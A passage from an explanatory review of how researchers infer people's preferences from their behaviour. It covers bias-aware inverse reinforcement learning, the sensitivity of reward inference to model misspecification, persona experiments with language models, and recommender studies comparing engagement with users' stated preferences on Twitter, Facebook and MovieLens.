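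This is a large gain from a model that predicted the choices themselves only about 2% better. But the result comes from only six sets of districts, and the inferred utilities matched the rankings only after the researchers restricted the model's parameters to values they considered plausible. Judging whether a district looks compact is also quite different from wanting something. People produced the rankings too, so the comparison would not reveal an error that affects both choosing and ranking.

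#### Forgetting and failing to notice

Limited memory can produce behaviour that looks like a strange taste. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) simulates an agent that looks at an object in one room and then has to walk to the matching object at one end of a corridor. With a perfect memory, it looks once and goes straight there. If it has a 40% chance of forgetting at each step, it lingers over the object first. At 70%, it turns back to check. If it always forgets, it guesses without looking. An analyst who assumed perfect memory might conclude that the agent at 70% likes walking back and forth.

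Zhu and colleagues' program estimated the rate of forgetting from the agent's movements, and its average error fell by 90% within 45 steps. Early on, it could confuse a 40% rate with a 60% rate because both lead to similar movements. The researchers supplied the layout, the goal and the way memories fade, and they say their account of memory is probably too simple for realistic agents.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, similarly inferred simulated drivers' habits of attention from their routes. The drivers plan using only some of the objects on the road, and weigh the benefit of a better plan against the effort of keeping another object in mind. They also differ in what they habitually notice. For example, someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look out for ice that someone from southern California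 would overlook. For each set of objects a driver might have noticed, the program calculates how likely her route would be if she had planned with only those objects. It then combines the results to infer her habits.

For 1,000 simulated drivers on a simple grid, the program accurately recovered their habits of noticing ice and traffic cones. It was less accurate about parked cars. Hitting one carries such a large penalty that drivers tend to notice it whatever their habits, so their routes provide little evidence of the habit. The researchers also gave one inattentive driver's routes to standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that drivers see everything. It could explain her driving over ice only by adding a reward for doing so. Even with extra allowances for noise and impatience, the driver it produced was erratic and sometimes failed to reach her destination. She also mostly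 avoided one of the two ice patches, though the original driver had crossed both about equally often.

Banerjee and colleagues recovered the habits of 215 simulated drivers in ten real traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, using the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving for each driver. But the program was given the drivers' preferences, and it used the same model of attention that had generated their behaviour. The study therefore shows that an analyst can infer biases when preferences are known and the model is right, but it did not test human drivers.

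Methods that ignore such biases have been applied at a much larger scale. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps system that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%, so a method can be useful without a model of bias. But if many drivers take a slow road because they have never noticed the fast one, a system that assumes they know their options will wrongly infer that they prefer the slow road.

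#### Fitting preferences and errors at once

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate preferences and biases together, though in language models instead of people. They told the language models to adopt one of 24 sets of priorities and had them play three games in which a player's own payoff could conflict with other players' payoffs, equality or the environment. Their model of these choices gives each of the four concerns a weight. It also allows for five kinds of imperfect decision: discounting later outcomes, sometimes planning only one step ahead, choosing imprecisely, repeating the previous action and acting at random.

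This model predicted new choices better than models that assumed optimal planning, and a version fitted to one game had some success in predicting choices in the others. Preferences measured with 15 standard tests did not consistently predict play. The weights broadly matched the priorities in the instructions, but they varied between games and between language models. The instructions are also an imperfect check on the weights, because a mismatch could mean either that the estimate was wrong or that the language model had not adopted the priority.

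### The biases nobody listed

Each of these programs can detect only the biases built into it. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) reviews this work and observes that models of limited minds tend to target particular limits, such as memory or planning depth. Evans and colleagues model a walker who can be tempted but never forgets where the cafe is, while Zhu and colleagues model forgetting without temptation. If a forgetful woman walked past the cafe and settled for a donut, Evans and colleagues' program could explain her choice only as temptation, a false belief, random error or a taste for donuts.

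*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) gives the more familiar case of a graduate student who loses sleep to meet a deadline and misses it anyway. An analyst who knows that people tend to underestimate how long a task will take can conclude that the student wanted to finish on time. If the analyst assumed noisy rationality instead, it would be just as plausible that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. A program that allowed only for hyperbolic discounting would probably attribute the missed deadline to procrastination.

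An analyst could add underestimation to the program, then forgetting, inattention and other biases psychologists have documented. But each added bias is another possible explanation for the same behaviour, so the conclusion depends more on how common the analyst thinks each bias is. Some researchers have tried to learn the biases from data instead. An analyst who leaves a bias out may not notice, because the program will still return preferences and may even predict the person's next choice correctly.

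## Tests in which the true preferences are known

To find out whether a program has left out a bias, an analyst would have to compare the preferences it infers with the real ones, and people's real preferences aren't known. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* that asking volunteers what they want doesn't solve this, because their answers may be biased too. If researchers wrongly trusted those answers and used them to check what a program inferred from the volunteers' actions, they would never discover the mistake.

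Many machine-learning researchers test inference methods on simulated agents. They give an agent a reward function and a bias, show an inference program only what the agent does, and compare the reward function the program infers with the one they wrote. A method that fails this test is unlikely to work on people, who are more complicated. Passing is weaker evidence, because people may not have a definite reward function and may have biases that nobody yet knows how to program.

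### Learning the decision process

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn an agent's decision process from data instead of assuming it. Their agents moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties and the agent might slip sideways on any move. One agent planned perfectly. Two were the naive and sophisticated discounters from the donut-shop model, one looked only a few steps ahead, one underestimated the risk of slipping and one overestimated it. Each of these six also had a noisy version, which made twelve agents.

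The researchers used a neural network to model the decision process. The network took a map and a set of rewards, and produced a move for every square. The researchers could hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network until it reproduced an agent's moves, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards.

Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the researchers needed extra assumptions. They first assumed that an agent plans the same way on similar maps, so they could learn from thousands of maps at once. That still allows the mirror image, an agent that seeks the worst outcome under reversed rewards, so they added one of two further assumptions. In one version, they knew the rewards on 7,000 maps, learned the agent's way of planning from those, and inferred the rewards on another 1,000. In the other, they knew no rewards but assumed that the agent was close to optimal, so they first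 trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

To score a method, they gave the inferred rewards to a perfect planner and measured how much of the available true reward it collected.

| Method | Average over twelve agents | Agent that plans perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% |
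| Network that learns from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% |
| Network that starts near optimal, then learns | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| Network that learns without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact calculation, with no biases modelled | 71.9% | 98.1% |

On average, both ways of learning the decision process beat both fixed assumptions. Without the near-optimal start, the network was the worst at inferring what the agent wanted, recovering almost nothing of value, but it was the best at predicting what the perfect planner would do when the walls moved. It got 72% of moves right, compared with 64% for the network with the near-optimal start and 26% for the exact calculation. No method could score very high, because several moves are often equally good.

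The last row of the table shows why Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed. For the perfect planner, replacing an exact calculation with a neural network lost about ten percentage points, and they conclude that such losses are much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their full results favor learning more than this conclusion suggests. The exact calculation beat the learned networks on all six agents without noise, five of them biased, but it recovered less than 9% for the noisy version of the perfect planner.

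Ignoring the biases did little harm in the noise-free cases. Shah and colleagues suspect this is because an agent that eventually reaches the best square shows where that square is, whatever route it took, and a perfect planner needs to know little else. This explanation would not apply to a smoker who gives in every morning if she wants to quit, because she never reaches the outcome she prefers.

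### When a bias gives more away

Chan and colleagues found that a biased person can reveal more about their preferences than a perfectly rational one, provided the observer knows the bias.

In one simulated test, a driver has to merge into a lane. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars whether or not she cares much about speed. A driver who plans only three steps ahead also merges if she cares little about speed, but if she cares a lot, she leaves the road to overtake the car in front. Her poor planning makes her behaviour depend on her preferences. An observer that began with four equally likely reward functions still gave the true one a probability of about 25% after watching the far-sighted driver, but about 50% after watching the short-sighted one.

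Random error can be informative too. Someone who always picks the better of two options shows which she prefers, but not by how much. If she sometimes picks the worse one by mistake, an observer who knows β can work out how strongly she prefers the better one from how often she makes that mistake, as in the earlier calculation for the smoker.

Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small random environments. Given enough observations, seven of them, including optimism and an illusion of control, allowed better inference at one or more strengths than perfect rationality did. At other strengths, many of these biases made inference worse.

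All this assumes that the observer has the right model. When Chan and colleagues' observer assumed noisy rationality instead, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, suppose a short-sighted walker heads for a nearby reward worth 1 because she can't see a more distant one. The distant reward is worth either 0 or 4 to her, and the observer thinks these equally likely. An observer who knows that she is short-sighted learns nothing from her walk and stays at 50%. One who assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 expects her to choose the nearby reward 73% of the time if the distant one is worth 0, but only 5% of the time if it is worth 4. He therefore lowers the probability that it is worth 4 to 6%, and to 0.4% after a second identical walk.

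A roughly correct model of the bias was often good enough. Observers who knew the type of bias but misjudged its strength, or who modelled short-sightedness in the wrong way, usually did better than those who assumed noisy rationality. But each agent had only one bias, of a known form, whereas an observer of a real person must first work out which biases to model.

### How much a small error can matter

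Every model of human decisions will be somewhat wrong, and even a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Their example has three places, which we can take to be a woman's office, a café and her home.

After work, the woman can go straight home or stop at the café. Arriving at the café is worth 1 to her and nothing else matters, so she stops. She multiplies the value of anything one step later by 0.95, but the analyst assumes 0.94. Her true rewards fit what he sees. So does a very different account, in which she gains 283 on arriving at the café and loses 300 on leaving it, because

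283 − 0.94 × 300 = 1.

Both accounts make the stop worth 1, so her behaviour can't help him choose between them. Suppose he settles on the second, and a helper later uses it with the correct discount factor. The stop now appears to be worth

283 − 0.95 × 300 = −2,

and the helper takes her straight home. If the analyst had assumed 0.95 from the start, every account that fitted her behaviour would have led to the right advice. A smaller mistake doesn't make him safe either, since an error of 0.001 can do the same damage with rewards about ten times as large.

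Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means that they rank all courses of action identically, 1 means that they rank them in reverse, and 0.5 means roughly that they are unrelated. No standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5 if the analyst is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about what the person's actions lead to. Skalse and Abate leave open whether hyperbolic discounting has the same problem. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), showed that a mistake about β is harmless by this measure, because it changes the size of the inferred rewards but not the ranking.

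Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too can construct a tiny error in the model that ruins the inference, but only by distorting the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that the analyst happens to observe. They then prove that under certain conditions

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model.

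The error in the model is the divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, and c is larger when behaviour changes more sharply with the reward. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the reward. The main condition, strong log-concavity, means roughly that an action which loses its appeal as some reward rises can't regain it as the reward rises further. If making chocolate better makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, making chocolate better still won't make them more likely to choose vanilla again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition, but in their simulations of several common biases, the error in the reward stayed proportionate to the error in the model.

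They also ran a test with ten volunteers, who played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The volunteers tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then tried to infer the pad's position from the program's flights. The closer their assumed model of the player was to this program, the more accurately they located the pad, and they saw no sudden failures as the model varied. They could check the result because they had set the players' goal, which isn't possible when inferring what a smoker wants.

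Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also object to measuring error by the numerical difference between rewards. If one reward function assigns a cigarette 0.001 and another assigns it −0.001, the difference is tiny, but a person should smoke according to the first and not according to the second.

The two results are compatible because the papers allow for different ranges of possible rewards. In most of their experiments, Hong and colleagues had to find one unknown number, such as the position of the pad. If the analyst in the café example had known that only arriving could carry a reward, that would have ruled out the account with 283 and −300. Hong and colleagues' limit for a mistaken discount factor also grows in proportion to the largest reward allowed, so it offers little protection when rewards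 can be in the hundreds. Skalse and Abate agree that ruling out such rewards might help, as long as the true rewards are not ruled out too.

That is a real risk, because large gains and losses that nearly cancel are common. For example, suppose a woman can borrow $283 and repay $300 a month later. If her monthly discount factor is 0.94, she gains slightly from the loan and takes it. An analyst who assumes 0.95 calculates that the loan leaves her worse off, and has to conclude that she made a mistake or enjoys being in debt.

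### Language models as test subjects

Researchers can also instruct a language model to have certain priorities and then question it thousands of times. In this kind of test, nobody has programmed the model's errors by hand.

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose between 240 pairs of hotel rooms on a user's behalf. The rooms differed in price, view, floor and other features, and the researchers used the choices to calculate what each feature was worth, as they would with a human survey. The values from three large models made economic sense but were generally higher than those from a study of real hotel guests. They rose when the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying, and fell when it described a student on a tight budget. Several smaller models gave no usable values, because they kept picking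 the first room or seemed to prefer higher prices.

These shifts show that the method responds in the right direction, but not whether it responds by the right amount, because nobody specified how much less a student should pay for a view of the harbour. Abels and colleagues did set numerical targets in their October 2026 study, which estimated preferences and decision errors together.

#### The parameters

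Abels and colleagues used three language models (Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8). In each round of a game, the model and a scripted partner each received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10. In the public goods game, each token a player gave away lowered that player's own earnings but raised the two players' total. In the collective-risk game, both could lose money if together they gave too little. In the third game, they drew on a shared stock that could collapse. The instructions disclosed the partner's strategy, so a wrong guess about the partner could not be mistaken for a preference.

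The researchers assumed that a player who ends with X tokens, while the partner has Y and the environment has gained E, values the outcome at

U = m × [(1 − a) × X + a × Y] − q × |X − Y| + e × E,

divided by 10 to set the scale. Here m is the weight on money and a is the share of it that goes to the partner's earnings. The weight on equality is q, which is negative for a player who likes unequal outcomes, and e is the weight on the environment. The sizes of m, q and e add up to 1.

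Suppose a player has m = 0.5, a = 0, q = 0.25 and e = 0.25. Keeping her tokens leaves her with 12, her partner with 8 and the environment unchanged, for a value of 6 − 1 = 5 before dividing. Giving some away leaves her with 8, her partner with 10 and the environment 8 better off, for a value of 4 − 0.5 + 2 = 5.5. She should therefore give, even though she doesn't value her partner's earnings in themselves.

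Five more parameters describe how a player departs from choosing the best action.

| Parameter | What it measures |
|---|---|
| β | How reliably the player picks actions with higher value |
| δ | How much weight later rounds get |
| ω | How often the player looks only one round ahead |
| b | The pull towards repeating the last action, or away from it if negative |
| ε | How often the player picks at random |

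Together they give the probability of each of the 11 actions:

P(action) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(full) + ω × P(one)] + ε/11,

where P(full) is the probability of the action when the player looks ahead to the end of the game and P(one) is the probability when she looks one round ahead. If these are 60% and 10%, and ω is 0.25 and ε is 0.1, the action has a probability of about 44%. A low contribution might mean that a player cares little about others, or that she didn't think ahead. Fitting all the parameters at once lets both explanations compete, although Abels and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee a unique answer.

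#### How well the estimates matched the instructions

Across all the weights, the estimates correlated with the intended values at 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the shared-stock game. The estimates clearly reflected extreme instructions. Players told to value only their own earnings had an average *a* of 0.05, and those told to value only their partner's had 0.93. But smaller differences were lost, with intended money weights of one-third and one-half producing almost identical averages in the games, 0.47 and 0.48.

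Some estimates also depended heavily on the game. Under instructions to care only about the environment, the target weight was 1 in both games, and the estimate was 0.99 in the collective-risk game but 0.42 in the shared-stock game.

Replacing the estimated weights with the intended ones made predictions of new choices worse, even when the researchers refitted the other five parameters. If these departures were just errors of estimation, the replacement should have improved the predictions. The language models therefore seem to have departed from their instructions consistently, or else the estimated weights were making up for something missing from the formula.

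#### Standard tests and other games

Of the 15 tests that failed to predict play consistently, ten were established and Abels and colleagues designed the other five. Each test poses one-off choices, such as how to divide money with a passive recipient. With no persona, all three models gave about equal weight to their own money and the other person's in these tests, and a high weight to the environment. In the games, they gave almost no weight to the partner's earnings and usually gave the environment much less weight than in the tests. In every game, a forecast based on the tests underestimated what the models would earn for themselves.

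Poor planning can't be the whole explanation, because the gap remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan. Abels and colleagues do not settle the cause, but they suggest that isolated decisions may bring out different priorities from games in which several aims compete and the outcome depends on another player. They also point out that researchers trust the established tests because the scores predict what humans do, and that nobody had shown the same for language models.

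Fits from one game were more useful for predicting choices in another. The researchers applied all the parameters from one game, unchanged, to another game. In most cases, they predicted the right action at least as often as a calculation that knew the instructed priorities and assumed perfect play. The collective-risk game was the best source, perhaps because it shares features with both of the others. Like the public goods game, it makes giving costly, and like the shared-stock game, it punishes players who are too selfish. The games also had the same range of actions and similar partners, so the success doesn't show that the estimates would carry over to a very different task.

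#### Why a persona is only an approximate answer key

A simulated agent's reward function is part of its code, so any mismatch with the estimate is an error in the estimate. A persona is only described in words, and the language model may not follow the description as intended. Abels and colleagues conveyed the intended balance of priorities without giving the numbers, and tried only one wording of each instruction. A language model might reasonably interpret "equally important" differently from the researchers. Training on human ratings may also have left it with priorities that a short instruction does not fully override.

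When a player told to care only about the environment gets an estimated weight of 0.42, it may have ignored the instruction. It may also have followed the instruction but misjudged how to protect the stock, in a way that the five error parameters don't capture. Or protecting the stock and earning money may have required such similar choices that the two motives were hard to tell apart. Abels and colleagues could rule out some of these explanations by running the same games with simulated players whose weights they had set.

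## Platform data: clicks against considered judgements

Online platforms record far more behaviour than any laboratory, but they have no independent measure of what their users want. A video company can see which clips a person watched and for how long, but usually not whether she was glad she watched them. Most platforms therefore rank content by predicted engagement, which covers anything users visibly do with an item, such as clicking, replying or lingering. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes the flaw in this approach, which is that a recommender system predicts clicks when its designers hope to identify preferences.

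Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform that cared only about pleasing its users could make the same mistake, though many people blame the results on advertising revenue. They compare such a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

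### Why a longer session can be worth nothing

In their model, a user sees one item after another, and two systems in her mind affect whether she continues. After each item, her reflective system stays interested with probability q. While it is interested, an item is worth v to her on average. Once it loses interest, items are worth nothing. To see each item, she gives up W, the value of what she would otherwise be doing. Her impulsive system reacts faster. With probability p, an item appeals to it and she moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave.

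Her visit therefore has two parts. Her interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and she gains v − W from each. Then she would like to stop, but impulse carries her through another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W. Adding the two parts gives

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1, and the platform tries two changes to its content.

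| Content | q | p | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interests her for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

Both changes double the average session, so a company that keeps whatever lengthens sessions would keep either one. But the first doubles what she gets from a visit. With the second, she enjoys five items and then sits through five more that cancel out everything she gained.

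The average length isn't enough to tell which change the company has made. The full distribution of session lengths would help in this example, but not in general, because swapping p and q leaves it unchanged. If v is 4, a user with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 gets 14 from a visit and one with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8 gets only 2, even though their session lengths have the same distribution.

In the table's last row, any further rise in p makes a visit worse than staying away. The model assumes that the user's reflective system decides whether to open the app and correctly foresees what will happen, so at that point she quits. The company sees her sessions grow steadily longer until she deletes her account. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the value that maximises session length always leaves the user with zero utility. It is also hard to interpret why someone never visits, because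 she may think the content is poor, or she may like it and know that she wouldn't be able to stop.

A company couldn't solve this by removing everything that appeals to impulse, because tempting items may also be better. Suppose v = 2 + 0.8p. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 then lengthens the session from 5 items to 6 and raises utility from 5 to 6. Raising p to just under 0.9 lengthens the session to between 13 and 14 items, but utility falls to zero. Longer sessions therefore go with higher utility over only part of this range.

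Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective system's preferences as the person's actual ones. This is a normative assumption, much like siding with the planner who sets limits on her phone. The model's other main assumption is that people foresee how long they will stay on a platform. The phone experiments give this some support, since participants predicted their own use quite accurately.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

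To find out whether engagement and considered judgement diverge, researchers have to ask users about the same items the algorithm ranked. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement.

The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the person followed. Comparing the two lists separates the algorithm's influence from the user's decision to follow angry people. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they described the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they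 wanted to see tweets like it.

The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Readers felt angrier after them (0.27) and slightly happier (0.12), and they felt worse about their opponents (−0.17). Readers might misjudge an author's tone, so Milli and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets, and got similar results.

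Overall, participants rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones, a tiny difference compared with the usual variation between tweets. They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. In Twitter's internal experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. Time spent and stated preference therefore both favoured the algorithm overall, although stated preference did so only slightly, and the two measures conflicted on politics.

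#### A feed built from people's answers

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each person's roughly twenty tweets as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's.

The drawback was that people saw less from their political opponents, which accounted for almost all of the fall in partisanship. The feed also contained less hostility, but mainly because it left out attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Someone who thinks people should hear from their opponents might reasonably prefer the algorithm's feed for that reason.

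Part of this drawback may come from the small pool of tweets. The algorithm had selected about half of them for engagement, and polite tweets from the other side may have been rare. When Milli and colleagues broke ties by preferring tweets without hostility towards the other side, the feed became much less hostile and did not increase people's exposure to their own side. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they answered questions about each tweet, which people don't normally do.

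### Habits that people would not endorse

By contrast, a Facebook study, *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023), suggests that following stated preferences would show people more content from outside their own group. The study starts from evidence that snap decisions are more prejudiced than slow ones. If so, an algorithm that learns from snap decisions should favour a user's own group more than she would on reflection.

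They first tested this with 981 people who each chose four films recommended by strangers. The researchers randomly assigned the strangers names that suggested a particular race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds, while others had 15 minutes and a slower clock. The rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the name suggested someone from their own group, compared with 1.4 points for the unhurried ones. This pattern did not recur in a second experiment with 753 white men, where the differences were 0.5 points when rushed and 0.8 when not, neither statistically significant.

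The algorithms that Agan and colleagues trained on these choices showed a clearer pattern. In the first experiment, the algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than others, and the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher. In the second, the gaps were 3.3 and 1.9 places. Ranking can magnify a small difference in choices. If people choose own-group films 18% of the time and otherwise similar films 17.5% of the time, hardly anyone would notice, but an algorithm that sorts by predicted choice will put every own-group film first.

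#### News Feed and friend suggestions

Agan and colleagues then interviewed 662 American Facebook users over video calls. Each user shared their screen and rated the personal posts among the first 60 in their News Feed on a scale from 1 ("can skip") to 7. Among posts that a user rated equally, those from friends of the same race appeared 1.19 places higher on average. Among 200 users in India, where the researchers compared Hindus with Muslims, the gap was 1.11 places.

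Facebook's friend suggestions showed no detectable gap in either country. This fits the theory, because users report thinking harder about whom to befriend than about which posts to react to, though the two algorithms differ in many other ways.

The researchers also looked at recent behaviour for 104 of the Americans. Of the ten posts each user said they most wanted to see, 44.7% were by people of the user's own race. The share was 50.5% for the first ten posts Facebook showed them and 59.9% for the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. Taken at face value, users' reactions and comments would imply a preference for their own race that their ratings did not show.

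Her reactions also depend on what Facebook had shown her. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that this makes the problem worse over time. Quick emotional reactions are frequent and easy to predict, so algorithms learn them first, then show people more of what provokes them, and the new reactions become the next round of data. The paper does not test this theory, but it cites the MusicLab experiment, in which participants saw unknown songs ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs got most of the downloads, but these songs differed between groups that had started out identically. A song's popularity was a poor guide to how much people liked it when they couldn't see the rankings.

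### Considered or merely flattering?

Facebook users may have given generous ratings to friends of another race because a stranger was watching their screen. Agan and colleagues argue against this because they did not tell participants that the study was about race, and none of the 50 they asked guessed. They also argue that participants would have had to keep a running tally across dozens of posts to hide a preference for their own group. But a participant could add a point out of politeness whenever she noticed a friend of another race, without keeping count.

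The researchers also argue that politeness should have distorted the results for friend suggestions, where they found no gap. This argument is less convincing, because they asked users how familiar each suggested person was, not how much they wanted to see that person. People have little reason to be polite about whether they recognise someone.

The Twitter participants do not seem to have answered especially politely. To appear fair-minded, they could have welcomed tweets from their political opponents and rejected tweets attacking those opponents, but they did neither. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's political side may be partly a deliberate preference, while favouring one's race on Facebook is more of a reflex. That would explain why stated preferences reduce racial but not political favouritism. However, the results would look the same if people favoured both groups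 deliberately but thought only political favouritism was respectable enough to admit.

An answer can also be sincere but not considered. Twitter users judged each tweet just after reading it, so someone who read an infuriating tweet may have said "no" while still angry.

#### Choosing news for oneself and for others

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave young Americans one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react to them as they normally would. Participants then had more time to think as they divided ten coins among eight similar posts, according to how much they wanted such content in an ideal feed. They reacted to unreliable sources about as often as to reliable ones, but gave reliable sources significantly more coins.

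The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers interviewed only people who had one (20 in the final sample). They counted a gap when someone reacted to low-quality news after giving that kind of post one coin or none. People had ten coins for eight posts, an average of 1.25 each, so giving a post one coin is hardly a rejection. A person might also react to a conspiracy theory to mock it.

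In the interviews, each participant chose one of three fictional people (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative) and arranged up to 15 posts into an ideal feed for that person. Kim and colleagues hoped that participants would worry less about how they came across when choosing for someone else. Most put trustworthy sources at the top and included both political sides. One participant placed Fox News next to CNN so that the reader would not get only one kind of content. The feeds were about as politically mixed as a feed that ranked the same posts by engagement.

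The two studies asked different questions, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The Twitter study asked about single posts, and following people's answers reduced what they saw from opponents. But a person can dislike each of her opponents' posts and still think that a good feed should include some. A platform that adds up her answers about single posts would miss that. People may also recommend a more balanced feed to others than they would choose for themselves, so a feed designed for an imaginary activist is better evidence of what someone thinks people should read than of what she wants to read herself.

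Four participants built feeds that looked more like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, thinking like a company that wanted to keep people on its site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable, so they favoured posts that grabbed attention. These two were probably sincere about their values, but like Harsanyi's patient who asks for the wrong medicine, they lacked the information to choose what would serve their aims.

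#### Checking answers against later experience

One way to test an answer is to see whether it predicts how the person feels afterwards. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) asked members of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, to guess how they would rate particular films. A single guess predicted the later rating better than all the site's machine signals combined, and adding it to those signals cut the prediction error by a quarter. Asking people how certain they were added little, and the most certain were somewhat too optimistic.

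This is good evidence that people's answers contain information that their past behaviour does not. It is weaker evidence that the answers are free of self-flattery, because a member who predicts that she will admire a worthy documentary may also rate it highly out of duty. Members also ignored most of the prompts. Because answers are scarce, some engineers train algorithms on the few they can get. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes questionnaires as a more accurate measure of satisfaction than behaviour, but a much scarcer one.

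### Getting more out of behaviour

Agan and colleagues suggest using a small survey to correct a large set of clicks. A company would use the survey to learn which kinds of content people click on more than they say they want to, then rank that content lower for everyone. This relies on the survey answers being right.

Their other proposal compares two behaviours that differ in how automatic they are, so it doesn't need a survey of preferences. Suppose people are 12 percentage points more likely to linger on a post from their own group and 8 points more likely to comment on one. If impulse distorts lingering twice as much as commenting, it accounts for 8 of the 12 points for lingering and 4 of the 8 for commenting, which leaves a real preference of 4 points. But the company has to know this ratio, and the behaviours must not differ in other ways. The second condition can fail because people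 often comment on a post to disagree with it.

#### Whether people come back

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose looking at when users return. They assume that a visit makes another visit more likely in two ways. Impulse has a strong effect that fades quickly, and the value she got from the visit has a weaker effect that lasts. In symbols, a visit *s* days ago adds

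a₁b₁ × exp(−b₁s) + a₂b₂ × exp(−b₂s)

to the current rate of visits. Here a₁ and a₂ are the average numbers of further visits that impulse and value each trigger, b₁ and b₂ are the speeds at which the effects fade, and b₁ is larger than b₂.

Suppose impulse and value each trigger 0.4 further visits, with decay rates b₁ = 2 and b₂ = 0.1 per day. Straight after a visit, impulse adds 0.8 visits a day and value only 0.04. Three days later, impulse adds about 0.002 and value about 0.03. Reopening the app within the hour therefore reveals little about its value, but videos that make people more likely to return the following week were probably worth watching.

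Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, enough data on return visits can separate the two effects. This doesn't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because Agarwal and colleagues supply the missing normative assumption, that whatever lasts is value. They tested the method only on simulated users and did not model long-term addiction. The method would probably assign cigarettes a high value for our smoker, because she has come back to them every morning for years. It could also misclassify a user who stays because her friends are on the platform as one who values the content she sees there.

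#### Users who train the algorithm

People who know that an algorithm is learning from them can change their behaviour to influence what it learns. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this is worth the effort.

Suppose a woman wants calm music while she works. Each calm recommendation is worth 5 to her, and each recommendation of a favourite singer, who distracts her, is worth 4. Her music service recommends the singer by default because everyone listens to the singer for longer than to calm music. If she accepts, she gets 4 every time. If she refuses, she gets nothing now, but the service learns what she wants and she gets 5 every time after that.

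Refusing is worthwhile only if she gives the next recommendation more than four-fifths of the weight of the current one. Shirali expresses this as the number of recommendations over which she effectively plans, which has to exceed

r(b) / (r(b) − r(a)) = 5 / (5 − 4) = 5,

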